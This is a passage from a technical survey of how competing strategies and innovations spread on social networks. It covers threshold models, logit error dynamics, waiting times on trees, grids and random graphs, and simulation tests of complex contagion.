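In their example, two players earn 11 each if both use B and 10 each if both use A. If they differ, the A-player earns 3 and the B-player earns nothing. B is better if everyone uses it, but its adoption threshold q is 10/18, or about 0.56, so by Morris's result no finite group can spread B on any network if agents must choose between A and B.

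When agents can use both strategies, B can spread on some network if the extra cost of doing so is below 40/19 (about 2.1) per link, and A can spread on some network if it is above 5/3 (about 1.7). Between these two values, either strategy can take over from a finite group on a suitable network. In the game with only two choices, this is never true of both strategies. Goyal and Janssen found that on a circle the advantage passes from B to A as the cost rises past 5/3. Oyama and Takahashi needed a less uniform network, with two kinds of position, for B to spread at higher costs.

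They also show that two networks with the same contagion threshold can behave differently when agents have the option of using both strategies. The tree with z = 3 and an endless ladder, where each agent is linked to two others along its rail and one across, both have a threshold of 1/3. Suppose that a matched pair earns 6 each on A and 5 each on B, while a mismatched A-player earns nothing and a mismatched B-player earns 3. Then q is 3/8, which exceeds 1/3, so B spreads on neither network if agents must choose one strategy.

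If using both costs 1.5 per link, B can spread on the ladder but not on the tree. An agent with one neighbour on B and two on A earns 12.5 by using both and 12 by staying on A, so it uses both. On the tree, its two neighbours on A then each have one neighbour using both and two on A, and they stay on A because it earns them 18. Oyama and Takahashi's working paper uses a cost of 2 per link, but the first agent would then earn only 11 by using both, so nothing would spread.

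Suppose a block of four agents on the ladder plays B, two on each rail. The two agents just beyond it are linked across the ladder, and each has one neighbour on B. If one of them adds B, the other has one neighbour on B, one using both and one on A, so it would earn 13 from B, 12.5 from using both and 12 from A. It switches to B. The first agent then has two neighbours on B and drops A. The next pair then switches in the same way.

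Any regular network with z neighbours per agent unfolds into the tree of the same degree. We match each agent on the tree to a place in the network, so that the agent's neighbours correspond one to one to the neighbours of that place. A spread that works on the tree can then be copied onto the network. This explains why the tree is the hardest regular network for B in the game with the option of using both, which Yu and Choi proved with a different argument. Links that close loops, like those across the ladder, can help B spread but never hinder it.

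### Two newcomers

A new format may face a rival that is just as new. Kobayashi (2022), in *Diffusion dynamics of competing information on networks*, derives the choice between staying on A, adopting one of two newcomers, B₁ or B₂, and adopting both newcomers. Staying on A has a payoff of zero. Adopting B₁ has the same cost on every link but brings a benefit only on links to neighbours who use B₁. The ratio of this cost to this benefit is B₁'s threshold, θ₁, and B₂'s threshold, θ₂, is defined in the same way.

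Let s be the cost of adding the other newcomer, as a multiple of the cost of adopting the first. The two are complements if s is below 1 and substitutes if s is above 1. (Kobayashi writes s as 1 − λ.) Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of neighbours who use each newcomer, counting a neighbour who uses both in each number. An agent adopts only B₁ if

n₁ > zθ₁, n₂ < s · zθ₂ and n₁/θ₁ > n₂/θ₂.

The conditions for B₂ alone are the same with the subscripts swapped. An agent uses both newcomers if

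n₁ > s · zθ₁, n₂ > s · zθ₂ and n₁/θ₁ + n₂/θ₂ > (1 + s)z.

Otherwise the agent stays with A or returns to it, except in a tie, when the agent chooses at random. If nobody uses B₂, the rule reduces to the ordinary threshold θ₁.

Kobayashi simulated two equally attractive newcomers, each with a threshold of 0.25, on random networks with four neighbours on average. Each started with 3 per cent of the agents. The result depended on s:

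- When s was above about 2, one newcomer took over almost completely, and each won about half the time.
- When s was between about 1.7 and 2, everyone ended up using both newcomers, or else some used both and the rest used only one of them. The two groups of single users never coexisted.
- When s was below about 1.7, everyone used both.

The change at s = 2 occurs because neighbours come in whole numbers. With four neighbours and a threshold of 0.25, an agent uses both newcomers only if more than s neighbours use each. When s is just below 2, two neighbours on B₁ and two on B₂ are enough. When s is above 2, the agent needs three neighbours on each, so at least two of its four neighbours must already use both. This never happens, because no agent uses both at the start.

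An average over many runs is misleading when one newcomer always wins. Kobayashi's approximate equations predict that each newcomer ends with half the population. That is correct as an average, but in each run a newcomer's share ends near 0 or 100 per cent. The even split is a saddle point, which the system approaches only while the newcomers stay exactly level, and any chance lead grows. In larger networks the initial chance lead is a smaller share of the population, so the winner emerges later. At a time when one newcomer had often taken over in small networks, this had rarely happened with 100,000 agents.

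Kobayashi, Ogisu and Onaga (2021), in *Unstable diffusion in social networks*, find that if two newcomers are neither complements nor substitutes, one may pull ahead for a while, but everyone eventually uses both.

In Kobayashi's model, two incompatible newcomers coexisted only when adoption was completely irreversible, and the final split then varied continuously from run to run. When 80 per cent of attempted reversals failed at random, one newcomer still won, only more slowly. Roca and colleagues found lasting coexistence with moderate switching costs. The results differ because a switching cost creates new resting states by raising the number of neighbours needed to make an agent switch, whereas random failures only delay a change that the agent will keep attempting.

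The number of neighbours each agent has probably matters too. Once A has disappeared and nobody uses both, agents choosing between equal newcomers follow the majority of their neighbours and break ties at random. In Kanoria and Montanari's simulations of that rule, a small lead led to consensus when each agent had four neighbours, but not when each had three. Two equal newcomers should therefore be able to coexist where everyone has three neighbours, even if switching is free.

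Many newcomers can also compete in Granovetter's crowd model. *Competitive Social Mobilization in Threshold Models of Collective Action* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2026) describes a version in which isolated people can join any group at least as large as their threshold and never leave it. Thresholds follow the same power law as in Fontanari's model of a single riot, where a larger exponent γ means people are more reluctant to join.

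If everyone will join any group (γ = 0), the crowd splits into tiny groups, half of them pairs. A higher γ makes people more reluctant to join small groups, which helps the largest group as long as γ stays below 1. A fitted curve gives the largest group about 41 per cent of the crowd at γ = 0.2 and 86 per cent at γ = 0.5. Its share approaches 100 per cent as γ rises towards 1, but at 1 it collapses to almost nothing because too few people will join a small group. If people draw a new threshold at every attempt instead of keeping a fixed one, one group takes everyone when γ is above about 1.5.

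Immorlica and colleagues find that their model with several technologies can also reproduce a limited alliance, in which two established firms make their products partly compatible to defend against a newcomer.

### Firms that choose their first adopters

In all these models the seed is given. Alon, Feldman and colleagues, in *A Note on Competitive Diffusion Through Social Networks*, let firms outside the network choose it. Each firm picks one agent, aiming for as many adopters as possible. Its product then spreads from neighbour to neighbour, but an agent reached by two products at the same time adopts neither. In a pure equilibrium, each firm picks one agent with certainty, and no firm would gain by choosing another.

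Alon and colleagues show that an equilibrium may not exist if some agents are more than two links apart. They also state that one always exists if all agents are within two links of each other, but *Finding safe strategies for competitive diffusion on trees* (2014) points to a published erratum, so that claim should not be relied on as first stated. The same 2014 paper credits earlier work with proving that a pure equilibrium exists on trees. Adding loops and firms can eliminate that equilibrium. *Multi-Player Diffusion Games on Graph Classes* (2014) proves that three firms have no pure equilibrium on any grid with at least five agents on each side, although four firms do have one on a hypercube of any dimension.

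Those products spread through a single contact. In *Competitive Rumor Spread in Social Networks* (2016), agents instead have a randomly drawn threshold for each of two products. Teytelboym reports in the abstract of a talk on such a model that a pure equilibrium always exists on trees and is easy to find. The analysis relies on an agent's cascade centrality, the expected number of adopters when that agent is the only seed.

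On a tree this number is very simple if thresholds are evenly spread between 0 and 1. An agent with d neighbours follows a single adopting neighbour with probability 1/d, and then offers the product to d − 1 others. Suppose that each branch beyond it yields one adopter on average. The branch that begins with this agent then yields

(1/d) · [1 + (d − 1) · 1] = 1.

A leaf always follows its only neighbour, so a branch of one leaf also yields exactly one adopter. By induction from the leaves inwards, every branch of a finite tree yields one adopter on average. A seed with d neighbours therefore leads to d + 1 adopters on average, including itself, wherever it is in the tree.

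A simplified version of the competition shows why an equilibrium exists. Suppose agents may adopt both products, so that each firm's only obstacle is the other firm's seed. A firm loses the adopters it would have gained at that seed and beyond it. If its product spread through all the agents between the two seeds, it would have gained one such adopter on average. The expected loss is therefore 1/d multiplied across those agents, where d is each agent's number of neighbours, and it is the same for both firms. With four neighbours each, a firm's expected loss is 1 adopter if the seeds are adjacent, 1/4 if one agent separates them and 1/16 if two do.

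Each firm's payoff is its own seed's degree plus one, minus this shared loss. Consider the total of the two seeds' degrees, with the loss subtracted once. If one firm moves its seed to another free agent, this total changes by exactly as much as that firm's payoff, so it is a potential function like the one that ensures agents settle when they revise one at a time. A finite tree has finitely many pairs of seeds, so some pair has the highest total, and there neither firm can gain by moving. Both firms look for agents with many neighbours, but either may accept a slightly less connected agent to avoid being next to its rival.

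## Which strategy wins when agents sometimes err

If agents occasionally choose the worse strategy, B wins in the long run on every finite connected network when q is below one half, even on networks where no small group of adopters could spread it if agents never erred. On a grid, the time this takes stays about the same however many agents there are, but on a random regular graph it can grow exponentially with their number, so B may never win in practice.

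### The logit rule

So far, every agent has chosen the strategy with the higher payoff without fail. Under the logit rule, an agent with n of its z neighbours on B chooses B with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(n − qz))).

Here n − qz is what the agent gains by playing B instead of A, and β sets how closely choices follow payoffs. At β = 0 the agent chooses A or B with equal probability, and as β grows the rule approaches best response. An agent is much less likely to make a mistake that lowers its payoff a lot than one that lowers it slightly.

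In the file-format example, with z = 4 and q = 0.4, an agent with no neighbours on B loses 1.6 by choosing B, and an agent with one neighbour on B loses 0.6. At β = 3, the first still chooses B 0.8 per cent of the time, and the second 14 per cent of the time. An agent with two neighbours on B gains 0.4 by choosing B, but still picks A 23 per cent of the time.

Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, derive the same rule for agents who always choose the better strategy but whose payoffs fluctuate randomly from one period to the next.

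### Why errors favour B when q is below one half

As before, the potential Φ is the total value of all matched links, and it changes by n − qz when an agent with n neighbours on B switches to B. Under the logit rule, the odds that a revising agent picks B over A are e^(β(n − qz)), which is the ratio of e^(βΦ) in the two resulting states. So if agents revise one at a time, the long-run share of time a finite network spends in each state is proportional to e^(βΦ).

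When q is below one half, Φ is highest with everyone on B. For 100 agents with z = 4 and q = 0.4, Φ is 120 if everyone plays B and 80 if everyone plays A. Even at β = 1, full adoption is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, times as likely as no adoption. As β grows, the network spends almost all its time with everyone on B. Economists call a state stochastically stable if the share of time spent in it stays above zero as β goes to infinity.

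The risk-dominant strategy therefore wins when agents sometimes err. This is B when q is below one half and A when q is above it. The winner need not be the strategy that gives the higher payoff when everyone uses it. In Oyama and Takahashi's example of a better strategy against a safer one, q is about 0.56, so if agents must choose one strategy, logit play settles on A, although everyone would get a higher payoff if all used B. In *Coordination on Networks*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013) study a game of this kind, the Stag Hunt, which has one efficient but risky equilibrium and one safe but inefficient equilibrium.

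Dall'Asta simulated the case q = 0.55, where A is risk dominant but full adoption of B gives the highest payoff. From a small starting share, B died out under every rule he tried. When at least half the agents started on B, more links per agent narrowed the range of starting shares from which play got stuck with both strategies in use, and unequal numbers of links widened it.

### The cost of moving a boundary

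On a regular tree with q between 1/z and 1/2, errors favour B, yet without errors B cannot spread from any finite seed. Only errors can move the frozen boundary between the two halves of the tree. With z = 4 and m = 2, the A-player at the boundary has one neighbour on B, so it would lose 4q − 1, or 0.6 at q = 0.4, by switching to B. The B-player there has three neighbours on B and would lose more by switching to A, namely 3 − 4q, or 1.4.

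But B's step, despite its lower resistance, does not lead to a lasting advance. The agent who has just switched still has three neighbours on A and will probably switch back when it next revises. One of its children could adopt B before then, which would add another 0.6 of resistance, but the child would be just as likely to switch back.

We can work out the total cost for any group of B-players on a network where everyone has z neighbours. If n agents play B and L links join them to A-players, the potential differs from its value with everyone on A by

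z(½ − q)n − L/2.

In the example, each B-player adds 0.4 to the potential and each mismatched link subtracts 0.5. A connected group of n B-players on a tree has L = (z − 2)n + 2 mismatched links, so the difference in potential is −(qz − 1)n − 1, or −0.6n − 1 in the example. When q is above 1/z, a larger group always has a lower potential.

On a square grid, it does. An agent beside a straight edge of B-players also has only one neighbour on B and loses 0.6 by switching. But once it has switched, the agents next to it along the edge have two neighbours on B, and each gains 0.4 by switching. One error can therefore add a whole row, and a row of three or more raises the potential. Physicists call this nucleation, where small groups of B-players tend to shrink but a group that happens to pass a certain size tends to grow.

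A single error can also widen the range between the lowest and highest equilibria that play can still reach. Neary proved that under best response without errors, this range can only narrow.

### How long the wait is

As agents move from all playing A to all playing B, the potential must first fall. If errors are rare, the wait is roughly e^(β × drop), where the drop is the largest fall on the easiest route. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, proved this for logit agents who revise one at a time. They also proved that the easiest route never requires an agent to go back to A, so finding it means finding the best order for agents to switch.

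Each agent on the circle is linked to the two nearest agents on each side. For z = 4 and q = 0.4, the formula for the potential gives the following drops.

| Network | Drop in potential |
|---|---|
| Circle | 2.2 |
| Square grid | 3.2 |
| Finite tree with leaves | 0.8 |
| Random regular graph | grows in proportion to N |

On the circle, two adjacent errors are enough, since the next agent then has two neighbours on B. On the grid, the potential is lowest when seven agents have switched. Neither number depends on the population size. On a random regular graph, small groups of agents have almost as many outward links as groups on a tree, so the potential keeps falling until a positive share of the population has switched. Montanari and Saberi's condition for this, in our notation, is q > 1/z. So the wait for B becomes exponential in N at the same relative threshold above which finite seeds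 stop spreading.

Glenn Ellison first drew attention to waiting times in 1993, when he compared a population in which everyone interacts with everyone else with a circle on which people interact only with those nearby. In the first population, with q = 0.4, about 40 per cent of people would have to switch by mistake before anyone gained by following them, so the starting state determines the outcome for a very long time. On the circle, a few errors close together are enough. According to *Effects of Network Characteristics on Reaching the Payoff-Dominant Equilibrium in Coordination Games*, Ellison took this as evidence that evolutionary models can apply to large populations whose members interact locally.

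Ellison's two cases differ both in how many neighbours agents have and in how the links are arranged. Montanari and Saberi separated these by comparing networks with few links per agent, and found that the arrangement determines how long the wait is. On a random regular graph the wait grows exponentially, as it does in the crowd, even though each agent may have only four neighbours. This effect of arrangement does not depend on the logit rule. Montanari and Saberi proved that the wait stays bounded on grids and grows exponentially on networks whose groups all have enough neighbours outside, for a wide class of error rules. The class includes Ellison's rule, under which agents err with the same probability however much payoff they lose.

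They also studied grids to which each agent adds k random contacts, choosing someone at distance x with probability proportional to x^(−r). If r is smaller than the dimension of the grid, many of these contacts are far away, and the drop grows in proportion to N as long as B's advantage is small enough. If r is at least the dimension, B spreads locally, as it does on a grid without the added contacts, but small, tightly connected groups can delay it near the end. The drop then grows at least as fast as ln N/ln ln N when k is large enough relative to B's advantage.

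Long links have the opposite effect in an epidemic, where one contact is enough for transmission and a distant link opens another place to spread from. When agents need two neighbours on B, a distant link mostly connects a B-player to someone who has no other neighbour on B. Montanari and Saberi (2010) point out that most earlier work on the spread of ideas used epidemic models.

### When errors are not so rare

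These waiting times apply as errors become very rare. If the error rate stays fixed, the number of possible groups matters as well as the penalty for each group. On a tree with z = 4, the number of connected groups that include a given agent grows exponentially with their size. If errors are frequent enough, this growth outweighs the penalty of 0.6 for each further member, and B can spread after all.

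Can, van der Hofstad and Kumagai (2019) analyse this case for a magnet that follows the logit rule in *Glauber dynamics for Ising models on random regular graphs*. On the infinite tree, each error rate has a critical bias towards B. Below it, the process has more than one long-run pattern, and a population that starts on A stays mostly on A for ever if errors are rare. Above it, the process has only one long-run pattern, with B in the majority. Can and colleagues proved that on random regular graphs, too, a bias above this level makes the process nearly independent of its starting state within a number of single revisions proportional to N log N, or log N revisions per agent.

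The next table converts their condition into relative thresholds for z = 4. The error rate is the chance that an agent chooses B when none of its neighbours use B.

| Error rate | B takes over quickly if q is below |
|---|---|
| 5.9% | 0.50 |
| 1.5% | 0.43 |
| 0.7% | 0.40 |
| 0.3% | 0.37 |
| 0.005% | 0.31 |
| close to zero | 0.25 |

Format B, with q = 0.4, needs an error rate of only about 0.7 per cent, which is plausible for people choosing software, although errors that rare would be hard to measure. As the error rate falls towards zero, the limit on q approaches 1/z, so the table links Montanari and Saberi's result to the contagion threshold.

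Below the critical bias, the proof is less complete. Can and colleagues showed that the wait is exponential right up to the critical bias in an averaged version of the model, where the links can change along with the strategies. For a fixed random regular graph, they proved an exponential wait only up to a bias that may be lower, and they do not know how long the wait is between that bias and the critical one. When errors are very rare, the exponent grows in proportion to β on a fixed graph but stays bounded in the averaged version, because the links can rearrange to form two unconnected halves, one on each strategy, with no mismatched links.

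### Why finite trees are quick

Away from its leaves, a finite tree looks locally like a random regular graph, but the leaves make it easier for B to spread. With z = 4, an agent in the second-to-last generation has a parent and three leaves as neighbours. Each leaf has only one neighbour, so at q = 0.4 it loses just 0.4 by choosing B while that neighbour plays A. If two of the leaves err, losing 0.8 in total, their shared neighbour has two neighbours playing B and adopts it, and the third leaf follows. These four agents then keep one another on B.

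The same thing happens all along the edge of the tree, and each agent further in adopts B once two of its children have. B therefore spreads inwards from the leaves, and the potential never has to fall by more than 0.8, however large the tree is.

Even when q is one half and errors favour neither strategy, the process forgets its start much faster on finite trees than on random regular graphs. In *Glauber Dynamics on Trees and Hyperbolic Graphs*, Berger, Kenyon and colleagues bound the time this takes, called the relaxation time. They let the agents switch one branch at a time, so the number of mismatched links never exceeds about z − 2 times the number of generations. Since the number of generations grows only as the logarithm of N, the relaxation time is at most a power of N at every error rate.

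For z = 4 and q = 1/2, Berger and colleagues' condition implies that the relaxation time does not grow with the size of the tree if agents whose neighbours all play A choose B more than about 0.5 per cent of the time. On a random regular graph, the relaxation time grows exponentially with the size of the graph until this rate reaches 5.9 per cent. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the starting state would soon stop mattering in a simulation on a finite tree, but on a large random regular graph the starting majority would last almost indefinitely.

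### A bound that holds on every network

Kreindler and Young look for conditions under which B spreads quickly whatever the network. They start with everyone on A, fix the error rate, and ask how long half the population takes to adopt B. On regular networks of any size and degree, this time is bounded if the initial error rate is at least 5 per cent and the payoff from matching on B exceeds that from matching on A by more than 83 per cent. This payoff condition is equivalent to a relative threshold q below about 0.353.

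The argument uses only the average share of an agent's neighbours who play B, which on a regular network equals x, the share of all agents who play B. The arrangement of links determines how unevenly these neighbours are distributed across agents, and Kreindler and Young assume the distribution that is worst for B. If the expected share of agents choosing B still exceeds x for every x up to one half, B tends to grow on every regular network.

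For the file formats, with z = 4 and q = 0.4, suppose the initial error rate is 10 per cent. When half the population plays B, the worst case for B is that two thirds of agents have one neighbour on B and the other third have four. The first group chooses B with probability 0.305 and the second with probability 0.964. The average is 0.525, which exceeds one half by 0.025, so B tends to spread. Kreindler and Young's formula divides 0.42 by this excess, which means that format B reaches a majority within an average of 17 revisions per agent on any network where everyone has four neighbours. The calculation gives no bound if the initial error rate is below about 5.6 per cent.

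Such error rates are not small, and they persist when B wins. In this example, an agent whose neighbours all use format B still picks A in one revision out of 28. The bound therefore concerns how soon most agents adopt B, and the population will not settle with every agent using it.

For networks with unequal degrees, Kreindler and Young weight each agent by its number of links. With a 5 per cent error rate and a payoff gain of 150 per cent, half of this weighted population adopts B within 80 revisions per agent on average. In another of their examples, a new communication technology is twice as good as the old one. If people reconsider once a week and at first choose the better option nine times out of ten, the new technology becomes widespread in less than seven months. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* extends the approach to networks with one-way links and to several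 competing innovations.

These results are compatible with Montanari and Saberi's because the two papers study different limits. Montanari and Saberi let the error rate go to zero and wait for everyone to adopt B. Kreindler and Young fix the error rate high enough that B can displace A without a rare coincidence of errors, and they measure the time until half the agents have adopted B. As the error rate falls, the gain they require rises. For agents with at most D neighbours, a gain of more than D − 2 is always enough, which means q < 1/D. On a D-regular network, 1/D is also the contagion threshold of the tree, and Montanari and Saberi's slow range begins just above it.

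### Too little noise and too much memory

In simulations on random regular graphs with z = 4, Dall'Asta started with frequent errors and gradually made them rarer. Logit play ended at the state with the highest potential, which is everyone on B when q is below one half and everyone on A when q is above it. But choices are nearly random at the start, so about half the agents already play B, and this procedure does not test whether a population settled on A can leave it.

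From such a start, nearly noiseless play can stay trapped at low adoption for any practical length of time. Differences between agents' thresholds make escape easier. Dall'Asta considered thresholds with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a mean of 0.32, which is just too high for best-response agents to escape. He found a series of equilibria along which adoption and the potential rise together, and logit agents escaped in his simulations, even on large networks. At a mean of 0.45 he found no such series, so B would spread only after a rare run of errors.

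Memory can also keep B from spreading. In fictitious play, agents respond to an initial belief combined with how often each neighbour has played B. Dall'Asta ran this rule on 10,000 agents, about 0.1 per cent of whom started out favouring B. The more weight agents gave their initial beliefs, the more easily the population got stuck with few B-players. He set β at 10, so at q = 0.35 an agent certain that all its neighbours play A picks B about once in a million choices.

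Under reinforcement learning, agents keep a running score of what each strategy has earned them. If they discount old payoffs very slowly, a tiny starting group succeeds only at about the same thresholds as under best response. If they forget everything after each round, the rule becomes the logit rule, and Dall'Asta expects B to win whenever q is below one half. Agents who average their payoffs over many games before updating their scores also get stuck more often, because averaging removes the chance fluctuations that would let them escape.

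Roca and colleagues added logit noise to their model with switching costs. In their example with six neighbours, q = 0.25 and both costs at 0.2, low to moderate noise kept the overall pattern but shifted the outcome further towards B, the better option. This is because, when an agent's neighbours are evenly split, an A-player gains 0.05 per link by switching, after paying the cost, while a B-player loses 0.45, so random choices move more agents to B than away from it. The simulations ran for 1,000 rounds, and running them for 10,000 made no difference. A takeover that needs a rare coincidence might not occur even in the longer runs, so A's survival in them does not prove that it would last.

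## Checking the tree calculation against finite networks and human behaviour

On large random regular graphs, simulations should reproduce the tree calculation closely unless the seed is near its critical size. Human behaviour fits the model less well. In the best-known experiment, many participants adopted after hearing from a single contact, which is inconsistent with a threshold of two.

### Running the test

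For z = 4 and m = 2, where the critical seed is 1/9, a test could go as follows:

1. Generate a random regular graph of 10,000 agents with four neighbours each.
2. Choose a seed share, and put exactly that share of the agents, picked at random, on B.
3. Let everyone on A revise at once, and repeat until a whole round passes without a switch.
4. Record the final share, and count the run as a takeover if it exceeds two thirds.
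5. Repeat with 100 new graphs for each seed share, using shares of 5, 8, 10, 10.5, 11, 11.5 and 12 per cent.
6. Do it all again with 20,000 agents.

*Dynamics of diffusion on monoplex and multiplex networks* (Kobayashi and Onaga, 2021) uses a similar routine on random networks with unequal degrees, also with 10,000 agents and 100 runs. The line is at two thirds because Dall'Asta found that this network has no equilibria between 67 per cent and full adoption.

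The average over all runs can mislead when individual runs end far apart, as it can with two equally attractive newcomers. It is better to report how often B took over and, separately, the mean and spread of the remaining runs. With 100 runs, a takeover frequency near one half has a standard error of five percentage points.

### Finite size near the tipping point

Chance differences between seeds cancel out in an infinite network but not in a finite one, where their effects grow near the critical seed. Differentiating the two equations for the final share shows that, at a seed of 5 per cent, each extra first adopter adds 1.9 eventual adopters, including itself. This rises to 5.5 at 10 per cent and 18 at 11 per cent.

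Suppose that each of 10,000 agents starts on B independently with probability 0.11. The calculation predicts a final share of 30 per cent. The number of first adopters has a mean of 1,100 and a standard deviation of 31, and the critical number is about 1,111, so 36 per cent of runs start above the critical number. With a million agents, almost no runs start above the corresponding critical number.

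Fixing the number of first adopters, as in step 2, removes this source of variation. Results still vary because the number of agents next to two first adopters depends on where the first adopters are placed. Finite size also explains why Como and colleagues' runs, with 2,000 agents started almost exactly at the fixed point, split evenly between takeover and extinction.

Both kinds of variation shrink in proportion to 1/√N. Doubling the network should therefore narrow the range of seed sizes with mixed outcomes to about 71 per cent of its width, while the average final share from a seed of 5 per cent should hardly change. If the range does not narrow, finite size is not the explanation, and the program and the network's short loops are the next things to check.

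### What short loops change

Even the few short loops in a random regular graph can affect a test. On the infinite tree with z = 3 and m = 2, a seed of 60 per cent converts everyone. On a finite graph, if all the agents in a loop start on A, they never switch, because each has at most one neighbour on B.

A large graph with z = 3 has on average 2ᴸ/(2L) loops of length L, and each starts entirely on A with probability 0.4ᴸ. Summing from L = 3 gives an average of 0.245 loops that start entirely on A, and a 22 per cent chance of at least one, however large the graph. The holdouts on these loops are a negligible share of the population, so the final share still agrees with the calculation. But counting only runs in which everyone adopted would give 78 per cent instead of 100. With z = 4 and m = 2, small groups of holdouts almost never occur, so the problem disappears.

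Many short loops in a network can instead help B spread. On the grid with diagonal links, for example, B can spread from a small group that would stay confined on a tree.

In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, the sociologists Centola and Macy (2007) describe this in terms of bridges between neighbourhoods. They call a behaviour a complex contagion if people take it up only after at least two of their contacts have. A bridge's length is the distance it spans, and its width is the number of links in it. News or a disease can spread across a single link, but a complex contagion needs a wide bridge.

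Take a ring where each agent is linked to the two nearest agents on each side, and number the agents in order. If agents 1 and 2 play B and m = 2, agent 3 switches because it is linked to both. Agent 4 then switches because it is linked to 2 and 3. The bridge between the two pairs has three links (1–3, 2–3 and 2–4), and B needs all of them to spread. In general, B needs m(m + 1)/2 links, and the bridge on a ring with z neighbours per agent has z(z + 2)/8. With ten neighbours and m = 2, the bridge has 15 links and B needs three.

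Replacing local links with random ones narrows these bridges. It can also create shortcuts, but at m = 2 a shortcut between two distant neighbourhoods requires three random links close together, which rarely happens by chance.

Centola and Macy tested this on a grid of 40,000 agents with eight neighbours each, starting from one agent and its neighbours. They replaced a growing share of the links with random ones without changing any agent's degree. At m = 2, B took over in nearly every run until about 10 per cent of links were random, and in almost none beyond that. At m = 3, the limit was about 3 per cent. Below these limits, moderate rewiring made B spread faster. Every run ended with either more than 99 per cent of agents on B or fewer than 1 per cent.

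The failures agree with the tree calculation. Complete rewiring turns the grid into something close to a random regular graph with z = 8, and on the tree of that degree a compact group of nine can grow to at most 17. The seed's placement also matters. For scattered first adopters, the tree equations give a critical seed of 1.3 per cent, or about 530 of the 40,000 agents, above which the new strategy would take over the rewired network.

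*Complex contagions* (2022) notes that groups of contacts on sites such as Facebook can form wide bridges across large distances.

### Long ties when some people adopt early

*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) reaches the opposite conclusion about random links by changing one assumption. An agent with two neighbours using B still adopts B for certain, but an agent with only one now adopts it with a small probability ε in each round.

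They start with the same ring of n agents, keep the links between immediate neighbours, and replace the others with random links. On the original ring, B needs at least n/4 rounds to reach everyone, and n/2 if ε is zero. On the rewired ring, the time is at most

(4√n/ε) · (log log n)²

with a probability that approaches one as n grows. Random links therefore speed B up on large networks if ε is well above 1/√n.

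B first spreads slowly along the ring through agents who adopt it after one neighbour has. Once a stretch of L agents plays B, it has about 2L random links, which form about 2L² pairs. The two links in a pair lead to the same agent with probability 1/n. When L is about √(n/2), or 70 agents on a ring of 10,000, we can expect one distant agent to have two neighbours playing B. That agent adopts B, which then starts spreading outwards from there too.

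At ε = 0.05, the formula falls below n/4 only when n exceeds about six million, so on its own it is of little use for networks of ordinary size. The evidence for smaller networks comes from simulations that Eckles and colleagues ran on village networks in China, India and Uganda and on Facebook networks at American colleges. They started from two linked adopters, set ε at 0.05, and measured the time until 90 per cent had adopted. Randomly rewiring 10 per cent of the links reduced the average time in all five sets of networks. Adding random links also sped up adoption more than adding links between people with a contact in common. In the Chinese villages, adding 10 per cent more links at random had a greater effect than adding 25 per cent more between people with a contact in common.

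Centola and Macy had tried probabilistic thresholds too, and found that random links still hindered B's spread. Their result differs because their adopters kept reconsidering, so someone who had adopted after one contact would probably soon drop B. Eckles and colleagues' proof allows adopters to drop B at random, but only with a probability per round far below 1/√n. Long links also slow B down under the logit rule, where early adopters can switch back just as easily. Random links are therefore more likely to help with a purchase that is hard to undo than with a habit that is easy to abandon.

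In the tree calculation, this kind of early adoption means that B is only delayed where it would otherwise stall. If adoption is permanent and an agent with one neighbour on B has a new 5 per cent chance of adopting in every round, it will eventually adopt, and so will everyone else. If instead 5 per cent of agents have a fixed threshold of one neighbour and the rest need two, then with z = 4 a new adopter converts only 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 further neighbours on average, and B does not spread from a tiny seed. If a survey finds that 5 per cent of people adopt after one contact does, researchers need to follow the other 95 per cent for longer to distinguish these two cases.

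### Averages that ignore the parent

Mean field, a standard approximation, makes the error of using z instead of z − 1 in the equation for h. Kobayashi and Onaga compare it with message passing, their name for the method that leaves the parent out. In a network where everyone has three neighbours, under mean field an agent can receive influence from all three and then pass it on to "another neighbour", as if it had four.

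The tests used random networks with 1 per cent of agents seeded with B and a relative threshold of 0.2. B spread widely when the average number of neighbours was between about one and six. Message passing reproduced this range and B's round-by-round growth, while mean field predicted large cascades on networks where the simulations had none. When agents instead needed two adopting neighbours, however many neighbours they had, the upper limit disappeared because extra links could only help B spread.

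The mean-field error matters less as the number of neighbours grows. At m = 2, mean field underestimates the critical seed by 54 per cent with four neighbours, but by only 10 per cent with 20.

### When contacts change

Mean-field approximations are more accurate when agents have no fixed neighbours. In *From Continuous to Discontinuous Transitions in Social Diffusion*, Tuzón, Fernández-Gracia and Eguíluz (2018) simulated agents with ten neighbours. Agents adopt a behaviour with a probability that rises with the number of adopters around them, and drop it at a constant rate. The mean-field formula assumes that adopters are as common among an agent's neighbours as in the whole population. It matched the simulations when agents drew ten new neighbours each time. With fixed neighbours it was slightly off near the critical point, because neighbours who influence one another end up in similar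 states.

Under a strict threshold and permanent adoption, the difference can be much larger. With z = 4, m = 2 and a seed of 10 per cent, B stops at 22 per cent on the tree. If agents instead meet four new people each round, the share on B rises from 10 per cent to 15, 24, 42, 75 and 99 per cent over five rounds. B stalls on the tree because agents face the same neighbours who have not adopted it in every round.

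If agents can switch back, changing contacts can instead make B die out from some starting conditions that it would survive on a fixed tree, because the one-way recursion applies when contacts change.

People may also choose their contacts according to who has adopted. *Threshold cascade dynamics on coevolving networks* (Min and San Miguel, 2023) models this by letting each link between an adopter and a non-adopter break with some probability in every step. The non-adopter then links to a random non-adopter instead. The simulations used random networks of 100,000 agents with three neighbours on average, a relative threshold of 0.18 and 20 initial adopters. B still spread when the link-breaking probability was 0.4. At 0.8, the adopters ended up in small groups, cut off from one large group of non-adopters.

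More rewiring always narrowed the range of thresholds and degrees at which B could spread from so few adopters. Within that range, moderate rewiring sometimes increased B's final share because it connected people who had been isolated at the start. A large random regular graph with z of 3 or more has no isolated people to connect, so rewiring should mainly hinder B there. If m = 1 and a share c of links break before B can cross them, B spreads from a tiny seed roughly when (1 − c)(z − 1) > 1. With four neighbours, B fails to spread once about two thirds of the links break before it can cross them.

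All these models link people in pairs. Xie, He and colleagues (2026), in *Spreading Dynamics on Higher-Order Networks*, point out that pairwise links don't capture how people often adopt things in project teams, families and group chats, where several of them see one another's reactions at once.

### Experiments with people

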